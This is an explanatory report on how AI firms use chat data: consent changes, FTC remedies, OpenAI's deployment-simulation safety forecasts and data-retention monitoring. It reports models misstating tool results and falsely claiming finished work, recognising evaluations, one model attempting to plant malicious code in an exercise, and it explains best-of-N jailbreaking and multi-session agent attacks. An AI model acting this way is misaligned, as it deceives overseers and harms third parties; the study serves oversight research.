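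The Decoder argued that the design broke the GDPR, under which a pre-ticked box is not valid consent. That rule matters only if Anthropic relies on consent. Wheeler (2025), in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*, noted that the new policy also cites a "legitimate interest" in making sure that AI has a positive effect on society. GitHub also cites legitimate interest, in its case in developing AI, for users in the UK and the European Economic Area. Legitimate interest requires no consent, but its balancing test takes users' reasonable expectations into account. People who joined Claude under a promise not to train on their chats had some reason to expect that the promise would last. A misleading screen would also count against Anthropic in this test, because people can hardly expect a use that they failed to notice.

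Anthropic's announcement stressed that users always control the setting. When the news site TechCrunch asked what had prompted the change, the company referred it to the announcement, according to OODA Loop's *Anthropic users face a new choice*. Heise online attributed the decision to competition, which seems likely because Anthropic's main rivals were already training on consumer chats.

Some subscribers said online that they were cancelling, and one who had tried a privacy-focused rival came back within days. Comments like these can't show how many people left, but they do show what people feared, including that Claude would learn a researcher's unpublished idea from a chat and later suggest it to someone else. This is less likely for an idea that appears in only one chat, though the user would have no way to find out if it happened.

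### Quiet changes and deleted models

In the United States, the main federal check on such changes is the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces a general ban on unfair or deceptive business practices. In its guidance *AI (and other) Companies* (February 2024), the FTC warned that a company may break the law if it starts using customers' data for AI training and tells them only through a "surreptitious, retroactive amendment to its terms of service or privacy policy" (Consumer Finance Monitor, 2024). Security Boulevard's *FTC Warns AI Companies About Changing Policies to Leverage User Data* (2024) recalled a similar case from two decades earlier against Gateway Learning, the company behind Hooked on Phonics. Gateway had changed its privacy policy without notice so that it could share customers' data.

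Anthropic made the change openly. It published an announcement, emailed its users and made them choose. It did not train on old chats unless users resumed them, so resumed chats are the nearest thing to a retroactive change. The pre-set switch raises the separate question of whether people who saw the notice understood what they were accepting.

The FTC has since changed leadership and priorities. It deleted more than 300 posts from its website in March 2025, as Gizmodo reported, and Common Dreams' *Trump FTC Deletes Lina Khan-Era Blog Posts* described the removal of posts about AI's risks to consumers. Removing any one post has limited effect, because guidance only explains how the agency reads a statute, and the statute has not changed. The principle also survives in a proposed FTC statement of July 2026 about AI companies that secretly steer their models' answers, which DiResta (2026)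 describes in *A Look at the FTC's Current Approach to AI Regulation*. The proposed statement says that a company can't cure a deception with a disclosure buried in its terms of service.

But the FTC may now be harder to persuade that a broken privacy promise is deceptive. To count as deceptive, a claim has to be material, meaning that it affects what consumers choose. Christopher Mufarrige, the agency's head of consumer protection, argued in *Prepared Remarks for Venable Advertising Law Symposium* (2026) that people often care less about privacy than about price, so privacy promises may be less likely to be material. He made an exception for products that companies advertise as private. A chatbot company that had won customers by promising not to train on their chats would have more trouble using this defence than one that had never mentioned the subject.

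The FTC's harshest remedy is to make a company destroy a model, which lawyers call algorithmic disgorgement. Mintz (2024) traces it to the FTC's 2019 settlement with Cambridge Analytica, which required the firm to delete any algorithms derived from data it had illegally collected from Facebook users. In 2021 the photo app Everalbum was given 90 days to destroy all models it had built even partly with wrongly obtained user data. CyberScoop's *Forcing companies to delete their algorithms* points out that the same remedy could apply to a large language model. For a company like Anthropic this would be far worse than a fine, since one unlawful source could force it to destroy a model trained mostly on lawful data.

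The current FTC looks unlikely to go that far. Hughes and Whitford (2026), in *US FTC could be headed away from data-deletion remedies*, quoted Commissioner Mark Meador as saying that such deletions "are viewed as the more extreme measures", though he added that all options remained open. In its 2025 AI Action Plan, the government also told the agency to review its past orders and seek to change any that unduly burden AI innovation. In December 2025 the FTC set aside an order against Rytr, an AI writing service. The order concerned fake reviews, not training data, but the decision shows that the agency will reopen settled AI cases.

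A March 2026 settlement shows how the FTC now treats misused data. According to the FTC, the dating site OkCupid had given an outside company nearly three million users' photos, contrary to its privacy policy. The settlement bars OkCupid from misrepresenting how it uses data or how its privacy controls work, but it imposes no payment and orders no deletion. Clarifai, which develops facial recognition, received the photos in 2014. In April 2026, Clarifai told the FTC that it had deleted the photos, and it told a member of Congress that it had also deleted the models trained on them, The Next Web's *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos* reported. Clarifai did not say how long it had used the models.

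## OpenAI's use of consenting users' chats to forecast safety

Anthropic argued that its users' chats would improve safety but gave no figures. OpenAI published some in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026). The paper's method, deployment simulation, replays old ChatGPT conversations with a new model to forecast how often the new model will misbehave. The method doesn't train on the chats, but OpenAI took them only from people who let it use their data to improve its models, so each opt-out also removes a little of its evidence about safety.

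### How deployment simulation works

Before a release, developers usually test a model on prompts written by people or other models, or on real prompts that earlier models handled badly. These tests show how the model handles difficult prompts, but they show little about how often it will misbehave in ordinary use. A model that fails on 10 percent of a deliberately hard set of prompts might fail in one real conversation in a thousand, or one in a million. Test writers also tend to cover the failures they already know about.

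Deployment simulation starts from real conversations instead. If Y is the model already in use and X is the candidate to replace it, the method has five steps:

1. Researchers pick user messages at random from recent conversations with Y. They keep each conversation up to and including that message, which they call the prefix, and discard the rest.
2. X writes the next reply to each prefix, in a setting as close as possible to the live product.
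3. An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has recorded before.
4. The researchers add any new kinds to their list, fix the instructions for grading each one, and measure how often it occurs.
5. After X's release, they apply the same grading to its production traffic and compare the results with the forecast.

Williams and colleagues write X → Y for a simulation in which model X completes conversations that began with model Y. For a given misbehaviour, r(X → Y) is its rate in the simulation and r(X) is its realized rate once people are using X. They forecast that the two rates will be about equal. They measure the error by dividing the larger rate by the smaller, so if the realized rate is 10 per 100,000 replies, forecasts of 5 and 20 are both off by a factor of two.

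The simulation covers a single reply, so it leaves out how a user would have reacted to X and what X would have done next. The earlier replies in the conversation also came from Y rather than X. In early experiments, simulating several turns did not noticeably improve the estimates.

### The design of the study

The study used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. About 700,000 came from GPT-5.4 and about 200,000 each from GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, all "Thinking" versions, which write out their reasoning before they answer. OpenAI automatically removed account identifiers and identifying details before using the conversations, and published only aggregate figures.

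GPT-5 Thinking graded the replies for 20 categories of misbehaviour. Eleven covered harmful content or harmful treatment of users, such as hate speech, help with violent crime and encouraging emotional dependence. The other nine were mostly forms of dishonesty, such as falsely claiming to have finished work.

The researchers compared their forecasts with two simpler methods. In one, they used OpenAI's existing set of hard prompts, taken from real conversations that had led earlier models to misbehave. In the other, they assumed that each misbehaviour would be as common as with the previous release.

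Only the GPT-5.4 forecast came close to a true prediction, because the team made the others after the fact. It registered its GPT-5.4 forecasts in March 2026, before the release, then replaced them in April after improving its software. By then people were using GPT-5.4, but the team had not looked at the results. After looking, it found and corrected two errors in the figures for the simpler methods, and both corrections made simulation look worse by comparison. Making these corrections speaks well of the team's honesty, but it also means the final comparisons are not the clean test the team had planned.

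### What the forecasts got right and wrong

Simulation did best at predicting whether a misbehaviour would become more or less common. In the categories that the hard prompts also covered, the realized rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one release to the next in 13 cases. Simulation correctly predicted the direction in 12 of them (92 percent) and the hard prompts in 7 (54 percent).

That gap probably overstates simulation's advantage. Three of the hard prompts' six misses concerned extremism, where no model had failed any prompt, so the scores couldn't be used to predict the direction of change. In the 14 cases with smaller changes, simulation was right 8 times and the hard prompts 9 times. A developer learns only after release which rates changed a lot, so it can't be sure in advance which forecasts to rely on.

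The forecasts of exact rates were often close. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) gives the median error as a factor of 1.5. For GPT-5.4, simulation was more accurate than the hard prompts in 6 of 9 categories. It was also more accurate than assuming that nothing would change in 11 of 20 categories, but its average score was no better. If simulation and the no-change assumption were equally good, chance would produce a result at least this favourable to simulation about two-thirds of the time (p = 0.66).

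Many of GPT-5.4's rates were close to GPT-5.2's, which made an assumption of no change hard to beat. Simulation was more accurate than that assumption in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the other 9. A safety team cares most about the changes, but the overall result still shows that the forecasts added a good deal of noise.

Five of the GPT-5.4 forecasts show the range, in cases per 100,000 replies:

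| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2, realized | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, realized |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricating facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

In calculator hacking, the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The forecast for this behavior was 21 times too low, and reusing GPT-5.2's rate would have been much closer. But reusing GPT-5.2's rates would not have predicted that false reports about tools would triple.

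To find the source of such errors, the researchers had GPT-5.4 replay its own conversations. Any gap between this simulation (5.4 → 5.4) and GPT-5.4's actual rates must come from the replay software, since the model and the conversations are the same. They then compared this simulation with the 5.4 → 5.2 simulation to see how much changing the conversations mattered. The software caused most of the largest errors. With perfect software, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5. OpenAI had been generating replies through a different system from the one that serves ChatGPT, and says it has since fixed this.

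That is encouraging for using old chats, at least between similar models. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 served much the same product, and Williams and colleagues warn against assuming that the method would still work after a sudden jump in capability. They also found that for a typical category, rates varied more from week to week under one model than between one model and the next. Product changes during those weeks complicate the comparison, but the finding suggests that recent chats make better forecasts. If so, forecasting gives a company little reason to store chats for years, as Anthropic's terms now allow.

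Real conversations can also expose failures that nobody thought to test for. Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1, when OpenAI had no test for it. The researchers later simulated GPT-5.1's release and found that their audit would have caught the behaviour beforehand. The old conversations did not need to contain calculator hacking, because GPT-5.1 produced it when continuing them. This is one example, found in hindsight, of a fairly common fault, though it is hard to imagine a test writer thinking of it.

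### Whether a model can recognise a test

A model that behaves well only when it detects a test will look safer in testing than it is. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify transcripts from several sources as tests or real use. It labelled 98.9 to 100 percent of the transcripts from traditional evaluations as tests, compared with 5.4 percent of those from real traffic and 5.1 percent of the simulated ones. It seemed to rely on obvious cues, such as exam-style questions. The real conversations it mistook for tests mostly involved people trying out the model's abilities or asking for help with schoolwork.

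These figures measure what a model can detect when asked. Its unprompted reasoning is better evidence of whether recognising an evaluation might affect its behaviour. GPT-5.2 reasoned that it was being evaluated in 1.2 percent of samples from one group of alignment tests, which check for conduct such as deception, and in 26.8 percent from another. It did so in 0.018 percent of samples from real traffic, and the rate in simulated traffic was within a factor of 2.6 of that.

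The advantage is smaller when a model works as an agent, because a simulation must also imitate files, websites and other tools. OpenAI has a second model simulate the tools' responses, so that an unreleased model can't damage live systems. In a test on coding tasks from OpenAI's own staff, a judge had to tell a real run from a simulated one, and guessing would be wrong 50 percent of the time. The judge mistook the simulated run for the real one 11.6 percent of the time at first, but 49.5 percent once the second model had access to the original run, a copy of the code and other records.

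OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for a later model, describes a simulation on 54,218 staff coding tasks. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a possible test in 9.6 percent of them, compared with 2.8 percent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and 0.76 percent in the original traffic. Some of these remarks may have little to do with the simulation. According to a reply under the forum post *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tool errors and unexpectedly edited files trigger them, and seem to do so in real traffic too.

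### Forecasts before a release

OpenAI already publishes such forecasts. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) predicted that GPT-5.6 Sol would produce about as much disallowed content overall as GPT-5.5. It forecast that disallowed sexual content would rise from 0.05 to 0.07 percent of replies, and that disallowed mental health responses would fall from 0.03 to 0.02 percent. OpenAI judged the increase too small to change the model's overall risk and released the model.

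OpenAI compared two simulations, one for each model, so that faults in the software would affect both and largely cancel out. But it used a loose statistical test that would flag, by chance, about one in ten categories with no real change.

The fifth step has proved the hardest to keep up. OpenAI published experimental estimates for GPT-5.5 in April, but by July it had changed its software so much that it could not fairly compare the estimates with what happened. It promised to make such checks a priority. Until it completes them, readers of a new forecast have to rely on the track record from the research study.

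More conversations won't help if the grader can't recognise misbehaviour in them. For dishonesty and similar categories, the grader reads the model's written reasoning. For example, the reasoning may identify a claim as false before the model presents it to the user as true. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is less likely to contain such evidence than GPT-5.6 Sol's. A future forecast could therefore show less dishonesty only because less evidence of it appears in the models' reasoning.

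### Who is missing from the sample

The main sample excluded chats from OpenAI employees and from users who had opted out of model improvement, as well as temporary chats and traffic from ChatGPT Enterprise, the API and OpenAI's coding tool Codex. It also excluded chats with file attachments, which the software could not yet process. Most business use is missing because the contracts generally promise customers tighter control over their data. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that their rates best describe the remaining traffic, but they do not report how much they excluded.

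The missing conversations are unlikely to be random. As with Anthropic's setting, people with something to protect or hide have more reason to opt out. People who upload contracts want different work from those who type questions, and software built on the API sends the model its own instructions. It is much less clear whether models misbehave more or less often in the missing conversations.

Suppose OpenAI excludes 40 percent of its traffic, and the model misbehaves 50 times per 100,000 replies in that traffic and 10 times per 100,000 in the rest. The rate across all traffic would then be 0.4 × 50 + 0.6 × 10, or 26 per 100,000, but a perfect simulation of the remaining traffic would forecast 10.

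Checking the forecast after release would not reveal the problem, because OpenAI measures the actual rate on the same filtered traffic. It would compare a forecast of 10 with an outcome of 10 and count the forecast as a success. The published error of 1.5 has the same limitation, because it measures how well the method predicts behaviour towards consenting consumers. Another million of their chats would make the figure of 10 more precise but no closer to 26.

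Opt-outs could also make a model appear to improve. If a privacy scandal led the people with the riskiest conversations to opt out, the measured rate would fall even though the model had not changed. Williams and colleagues list privacy updates among the events that could make old conversations a poor guide to new ones.

OpenAI could reduce the bias by asking for separate permissions for safety testing and training. Anthropic also uses a single setting for both. Some people would still refuse both, but even a small sample from people who now opt out would show whether their rate is closer to 10 or to 50. The method needs the text of whole conversations, so privacy techniques that collect only summary statistics from people's devices would not work.

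### Why a million chats miss the rarest failures

Even a perfectly representative sample would probably miss very rare failures. If a catastrophic failure happens once in ten million conversations, the chance that a sample of one million contains none is (1 − 1/10,000,000)^1,000,000, or about 90 percent. OpenAI would need about 30 million conversations for a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one. A service that handled 100 million conversations a day would produce about ten such failures daily.

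In practice, the lowest rate the method can measure is much higher than one in ten million. OpenAI says it can't be expected to measure behaviours that occur less than once in 200,000 messages. In GPT-5.4's traffic, the study could rule out a new kind of misbehaviour only at rates above roughly one in 35,000 replies, assuming the audit catches anything that appears at least ten times.

Researchers could estimate rarer failures by oversampling the conversations most likely to go wrong and then correcting the estimate for the oversampling. This would still miss problems with a new model's abilities if no old conversation uses them. Developers still need people to deliberately attack the model to test for the worst dangers.

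### Public and synthetic substitutes

A company that could not use its customers' chats might instead use public ones, such as WildChat, a collection of a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. WildChat's users got free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in return for agreeing to have their transcripts published without names. Their consent is much clearer than consent through a default setting, but people who know that strangers will read their chats may not share the sensitive ones.

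Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 WildChat conversations, which were two or three years old, with GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. Their forecasts of misbehaviour rates were off by an average factor of 2.44, against 1.75 with recent private chats. If the true rate were 10 per 100,000, errors of that size would mean a forecast of about 4 or 24 with WildChat, and about 6 or 18 with private chats. The WildChat forecasts also correctly identified the better of two models 64 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Private chats clearly help, but for ordinary conversation they improve on WildChat by less than one might expect.

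Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, add that WildChat prompted calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 at about the rate seen in real use. But some forecasts were much further off than the average, and covering 95 percent of them meant allowing for errors of up to a factor of 11. About two thirds of the conversations in their sample had no more than two user messages, and 3 percent consisted only of a greeting.

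Forecasts from WildChat were least accurate for six categories related to tool use, where Sheahan and Carroll report errors about 37 times larger than elsewhere. That multiple is hard to reconcile with the average error of 3.6 they report for all dishonesty and similar categories, so the finding that errors were larger is more reliable than the multiple itself. Larger errors make sense here because people in 2023 rarely asked chatbots to carry out long tasks with tools. As more people use models this way, old chats will probably become a worse substitute for recent ones.

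Another option is to generate whole conversations without real users, as Anthropic's Petri does with conversations designed to provoke serious misconduct. Sheahan and Carroll had GPT-5.4 Thinking judge how 15 models from four AI companies answered 10,000 WildChat prompts, then compared the resulting ranking with published Petri scores. For the 11 models in both sets, the two methods gave the same order for 53 of 55 pairs.

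Sheahan and Carroll are unsure how to interpret this. WildChat may capture behaviour that carries over to high-stakes situations, or Petri's scores may mostly reflect ordinary faults such as overconfidence. They also worry that an OpenAI judge might favour OpenAI models. Changing the judge to o3 made almost no difference, but o3 is also an OpenAI model. A ranking shows which model is safer but not how often either one fails, and measuring failure rates was the reason for using real traffic.

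Companies can also study their own employees, as OpenAI did with its staff's coding tasks. In the GPT-6 Astra simulation, 34 of the 54,218 tasks were flagged for serious misaligned behaviour, compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Even after OpenAI removed the tasks in which either model's reasoning mentioned a possible test, Astra had about 57 percent fewer serious flags than Sol. Employees are easier to ask for consent than customers, but they are unusual users, and OpenAI warns that the result is mainly evidence about use inside the company. Similarly, GitHub could not tell from its trial on Microsoft employees how well Copilot would work for everyone else.

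### What outside auditors can see

Independent testers usually get access to a model but not to the conversations people have with it. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had access to GPT-6 Astra for three days. References to being evaluated appeared in the model's reasoning in 41 percent of samples at one of the higher reasoning settings and in 51 percent at the highest. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it found were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment either way.

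Bad results can also be hard to interpret when a model suspects it is being tested. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, put Astra in simulated hacking exercises where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra took malicious actions, such as trying to plant code in outside software projects, in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled out its use more explicitly. Astra often reasoned that the environment might be fake, and the institute could not tell how much this explained the attacks.

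Auditors can still find important faults without any user data. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) covers less than three weeks of testing before the model's release in November. With OpenAI's separate biological filters switched off, an early version rarely refused requests in a test about evading screening. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied a version that refused all of them. A random sample of chats would contain very few such requests, so a targeted test was better for finding this fault.

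Auditors are at a greater disadvantage when they want to know how common a fault is. They can replay WildChat, but they usually can't see a model's full reasoning. In Williams and colleagues' study, the average error for dishonesty and similar categories rose from 2.5 to 3.1 when the grader couldn't see the reasoning, though that difference could be chance. Auditors also couldn't have discovered on their own that WildChat's forecasts are usually within a factor of three of the real rates, because only OpenAI had those rates.

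Sheahan and Carroll suggest that AI companies compare public collections of chats with their private data and publish how closely the two match. Auditors could then use the public chats with a known margin of error, and nobody's private conversations would have to leave the company. This would require newer collections than WildChat, with longer conversations and more tool use, from people willing to let strangers read their chats.

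## Zero data retention and the monitoring of misuse

OpenAI's forecasts left out most business use because contracts with business customers limit what a provider can do with their data. One of the strictest terms is zero data retention, under which the provider does not keep a customer's prompts or the model's answers after processing them. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both concluded that this term could let serious misuse of their newest models go undetected, but at first they disagreed about whether customers had to give it up.

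Zero retention was already an exception to the normal terms. By default, OpenAI keeps API customers' prompts and answers in abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days, or longer if the law or a risk of harm requires it. A customer has to apply for zero retention, and some features store data even after OpenAI approves the request. Uploaded files, for example, stay until someone deletes them.

### Anthropic's 30-day rule

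On 9 June 2026 Anthropic began requiring 30-day data retention for two new models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. Both used the same underlying model, but Fable 5 had extra safeguards and was generally available, while only approved partners could use Mythos 5. Anthropic had been preparing the rule for months. According to its Frontier Safety Roadmap, staff finished an internal report in March on how changes to data retention could improve the company's safeguards, and by May a "major project" was under way for certain future models.

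The rule applied wherever Anthropic offered the models, including through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds. Consumers saw no change, because Anthropic already kept their chats. A business with a zero-retention arrangement could keep it for older models, but had to turn retention on in any workspace where it used Fable 5. Some customers therefore had to accept an exception to a contract they had already signed.

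Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that data is retained because some attacks become visible only across many requests. In best-of-N jailbreaking, for example, an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt, hoping one will work. If each variation has a 1 percent chance of getting past the safeguards, the chance that at least one of 300 succeeds is 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95 percent. A filter that checks each request alone and then discards it cannot detect the repetition, but a system with a month of records could easily detect hundreds of near-copies.

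Larger operations are harder to spot because their steps may not resemble each other. Anthropic mentions state-sponsored espionage and data extortion, and says that the most sophisticated misuse can be spread over several sessions and accounts. Some of the misuse it had seen involved credentials stolen from business customers. The account then belongs to a legitimate company, and the clearest sign of misuse may be a change in how the account is used, which nobody can detect without a record of its normal use.

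The argument for keeping some records is strong, but Anthropic has given less support for keeping them for 30 days. An attacker could wait six weeks between steps, and the records of one step would be deleted before the next.

Anthropic promised to limit how it used the retained data and who could read it. In its launch announcement, quoted in lebovic's forum thread *Anthropic requires 30 day data retention for Fable and Mythos*, the company said it would not use the data to train new Claude models "or for any non-safety-related purpose". That wording allowed it to train the classifiers that detect misuse, though Anthropic later said it had never trained on business data without explicit permission. Staff could not read the conversations by default. A small group of approved reviewers could read them in certain cases, such as when an automated system flagged possible harm, and each instance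 was recorded in a log that the reviewers could not alter.

One commenter in the thread objected that "30 days" was really a minimum. Anthropic's *Covered Models*, the page that lists the models under the rule, supports this reading. It says Anthropic will keep prompts and answers for "at least 30 days" and then delete them, unless they are part of a safety investigation or the law requires Anthropic to keep them. Anthropic's general policy allows it to keep flagged content for up to two years, according to *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies*, an article from DeepLearning.AI.

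### What the rule cost

The DeepLearning.AI article reports that many businesses declined to use Fable 5, but gives no number. Anthropic found that companies generally understood the security argument, but that many, especially in regulated industries, had difficulty using a model whose provider kept their data. A company that adds a new holder of sensitive data may have to notify all its customers and amend their contracts. Rules on privileged legal documents or drug-safety reports may also limit who can see them, however trustworthy Anthropic's reviewers are. These businesses lost some capability because of the rule, though they could still use older Claude models.

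The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs reasoning tests for AI, declined to run its verified tests on Fable 5 because it did not want to expose its private questions. These questions are useful only while developers can't access them, since a model trained on the answers can score well without reasoning. Anthropic had promised not to train on the data, but the foundation would have had to trust that promise, and a leak would have ruined the test for every other model too. As a result, a rule meant to make Fable 5 safer also left the public without an independent measurement of its capabilities.

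Anthropic expected some of this. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* quotes an August risk report in which Anthropic predicted that customers used to zero retention would dislike the rule. Anthropic also saw real risks to its business, especially if competitors did not follow, but considered the rule essential for detecting attacks that span several requests. Companies rarely publish such forecasts about their own products, and this one makes it less likely that safety was a pretext for collecting data. Anthropic stood to lose customers and had ruled out the most valuable commercial use of the data.

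### OpenAI's Private Safety Processing

OpenAI instead announced on 19 August, about a week after the risk report, that it would keep offering zero retention for its most capable models, and it previewed a system called Private Safety Processing. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention*, the Wall Street Journal saw the announcement as an attempt to win over Anthropic's unhappy customers.

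OpenAI agreed with Anthropic about the problem. Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, gave reporters the example of someone who asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation and about remote access and security tools in another. Each conversation could be ordinary research, but together they might point to an attack. OpenAI also wanted to detect AI agents that keep acting after a user tells them to stop.

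The system works roughly as follows:

1. The customer's prompts and answers go into encrypted storage that the customer controls.
2. OpenAI's automated systems examine related interactions together and look for patterns of misuse.
3. If they find one, OpenAI receives an alert that gives only its category and severity. The customer receives a full alert.
4. OpenAI decides from its alert whether to take action against the account.
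5. The customer investigates using its own records, and can choose to share some of them with OpenAI, for example to appeal.

OpenAI was also developing a version that stores the content on its own infrastructure, encrypted with keys that the customer controls. OpenAI's staff would have no copy of the keys. Both versions make an exception for images that may show child sexual abuse, which OpenAI keeps for manual review because US law requires it to report such material.

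Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst at Greyhound Research, said in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026) that Anthropic wanted enough content to investigate a case itself, whereas OpenAI wanted to hold the alert and leave the case with the customer. He also pointed out that no system can detect behaviour over time without remembering something. Under this form of zero retention, someone other than OpenAI still has to keep a copy of the data.

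OpenAI promised to begin the rollout and publish a technical white paper in September. By early November it offered zero retention with Private Safety Processing to approved API customers, and its documentation referred them to the white paper for details. The documentation also includes two exceptions that make the August promise less firm than it sounded. OpenAI can tell a particular customer in writing that some models are no longer available to it with zero retention. Under "Private Retention", OpenAI then stores the customer's content in encrypted logs that staff cannot review unless the law requires it. Under "Safety Retention", reserved for investigating or preventing severe risks, OpenAI can keep content that its classifiers flag, and staff can read it.

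These exceptions are sensible, since a provider that suspects a serious attack needs a way to investigate. But they mean a customer can't rely on zero retention for every future model.

### Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

The day after OpenAI's announcement, Bloomberg reported that Anthropic was planning to soften its rule. Anthropic set out the plan on 1 September in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, after consulting more than 100 customers, including every US bank that regulators consider important to the global financial system. Twelve days would hardly have been enough for those consultations, so Anthropic had probably started work before OpenAI's preview, though competition may have sped it up.

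Enterprise Frontier Safeguards keeps the monitoring but lets a customer store its prompts and answers in its own cloud account, under its own encryption keys and access rules. Anthropic's automated systems analyse a rolling window of this traffic for signs of serious misuse, such as attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons, or the use of stolen credentials. They send any flags directly to the customer, whose staff review them. The storage, the keys and the fully automated review are separate options, and the full arrangement requires all three. Anthropic charges nothing for the system, but the customer pays its cloud provider for the storage.

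Until the system was ready, Anthropic let eligible customers use Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 with zero retention, and it later added Fable 5.2. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that retention was essential. For these customers, Anthropic went back to checking requests one at a time, the method it had called insufficient in June. It limited the risk by choosing the customers, allowing only their internal business applications and reserving the right to withdraw the offer. But choosing customers carefully does little to prevent misuse through stolen credentials, since a thief would be using the account of a company Anthropic had good reason to trust.

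In late November, Anthropic opened a public beta that lets business customers keep the data on their own servers, according to *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* (Bonifacic, 2026). *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) explains that when the system detects a possible threat, it creates a "Safety Case" that contains no prompts or answers. The customer's security team can load the Safety Case into its usual monitoring software. Anthropic also promises not to use the data to train models or classifiers, which closes the gap in the June wording.

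The beta covers Anthropic's own platform and the Amazon and Google clouds, and Microsoft's will be added later. On Amazon Bedrock and in deployments that Google manages, the cloud company runs the safeguards and the data never leaves its environment. Those customers have to trust Amazon or Google more and Anthropic less. Thirty-day retention remains the default for Fable 5 and later models, so a business in neither the beta nor the temporary arrangement still has to accept the June rule.

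### What outsiders cannot verify

CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* quotes Anthropic as saying that its system gives customers "complete privacy". This is true only if privacy means that no person at Anthropic looks at their conversations. The DeepLearning.AI article points out that software has to decrypt a conversation to scan it, wherever the conversation is stored. A customer who holds the keys should be able to cut off access, but while monitoring is running, a program written by the AI company reads the text.

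Customers of Anthropic's system can set up audit logs, which should show when the program opened their data. It is harder to tell from a log what the program concluded or whether an alert revealed more than its category. As of August, neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had published an independent audit of its design or the criteria its software uses to decide that activity is dangerous. OpenAI's white paper is an improvement, but it is still the company's description of its own system. Anthropic's white paper on the June rule predates the new safeguards, though the July version of the company's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* referred readers to it. Gogia expected verification to be the difficult part, because security teams have worked with this kind of derived signal for a generation.

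Outsiders also cannot measure how much safety the monitoring adds. Pogorelec cites a September report in which Anthropic described an operation against roughly 50 organisations, where an AI agent delegated attack tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials between sessions. The case shows that such attacks happen, but neither company's announcement gives the number of attacks its system has caught that single-request checks had missed, or the rate at which it flags innocent work. Without those figures, outsiders cannot judge whether the June rule added enough safety to justify the loss of customers, or whether the newer systems detect as much misuse as Anthropic could have detected with its own copy of the data.

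They might detect less in at least two situations. First, an attacker could spread an operation over accounts at several companies, each with its own storage. The provider could compare alerts from those companies, but a step that looks harmless within one company may never produce an alert. Second, the customer could be the attacker. Sending the details to the customer's security team works well against a thief or a rogue employee, but it would warn a front company that someone had noticed. OpenAI at least receives the category and severity, and can suspend the account. Anthropic says its enforcement systems still apply to all traffic, but its September announcement does not explain what Anthropic learns from a flag.

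### Not training, not reading, not having

The dispute involved three promises that are easy to confuse: not to train on a customer's data, not to let staff read it, and not to retain it. Anthropic kept the first throughout, made the second with exceptions, and in June withdrew the third for customers who wanted to use its best models.

None of the arrangements below allows training on business data unless the customer agrees. They differ on the other two promises.

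| Arrangement | Who stores the content | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 30-day rule | Anthropic or the cloud provider | Approved reviewers, mainly after a flag |
| Anthropic, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with all options on | Customer | Customer's staff; automated monitoring |
| OpenAI, zero retention with Private Safety Processing | Customer | Customer's staff; automated monitoring |
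| OpenAI, Private Retention | OpenAI, encrypted | Automated monitoring; OpenAI staff only if the law requires it |
| OpenAI, Safety Retention | OpenAI, for flagged content | OpenAI staff |

Promises not to train on data, not to read it, and not to keep it protect against different risks. A promise not to train keeps a trade secret out of a future model's answers, but the provider's employees could still read it. A promise not to read addresses that risk, but a hacker who breaks into the provider's servers could still steal the data. Only keeping no copy protects against both employees and hackers, and it also means the provider has no data to hand over to a court.

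The stronger promises also limit what a company can learn about its own models. Under the June wording, Anthropic could arguably have used stored business conversations, a kind of traffic that OpenAI's forecasts lacked, to study how often Fable 5 misbehaved. That kind of study becomes much harder if only automated monitoring can open the records, and only to look for serious misuse.

### The order to keep deleted chats

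A copyright lawsuit by The New York Times showed that a court can override a company's promise to delete data. In May 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve all output logs that it would otherwise have deleted. The Times and other publishers wanted evidence that ChatGPT had reproduced their articles, and argued that people who used the chatbot to get around paywalls might erase their chats. The order applied even if a user had asked for deletion or a privacy law required it, so it also covered temporary chats.

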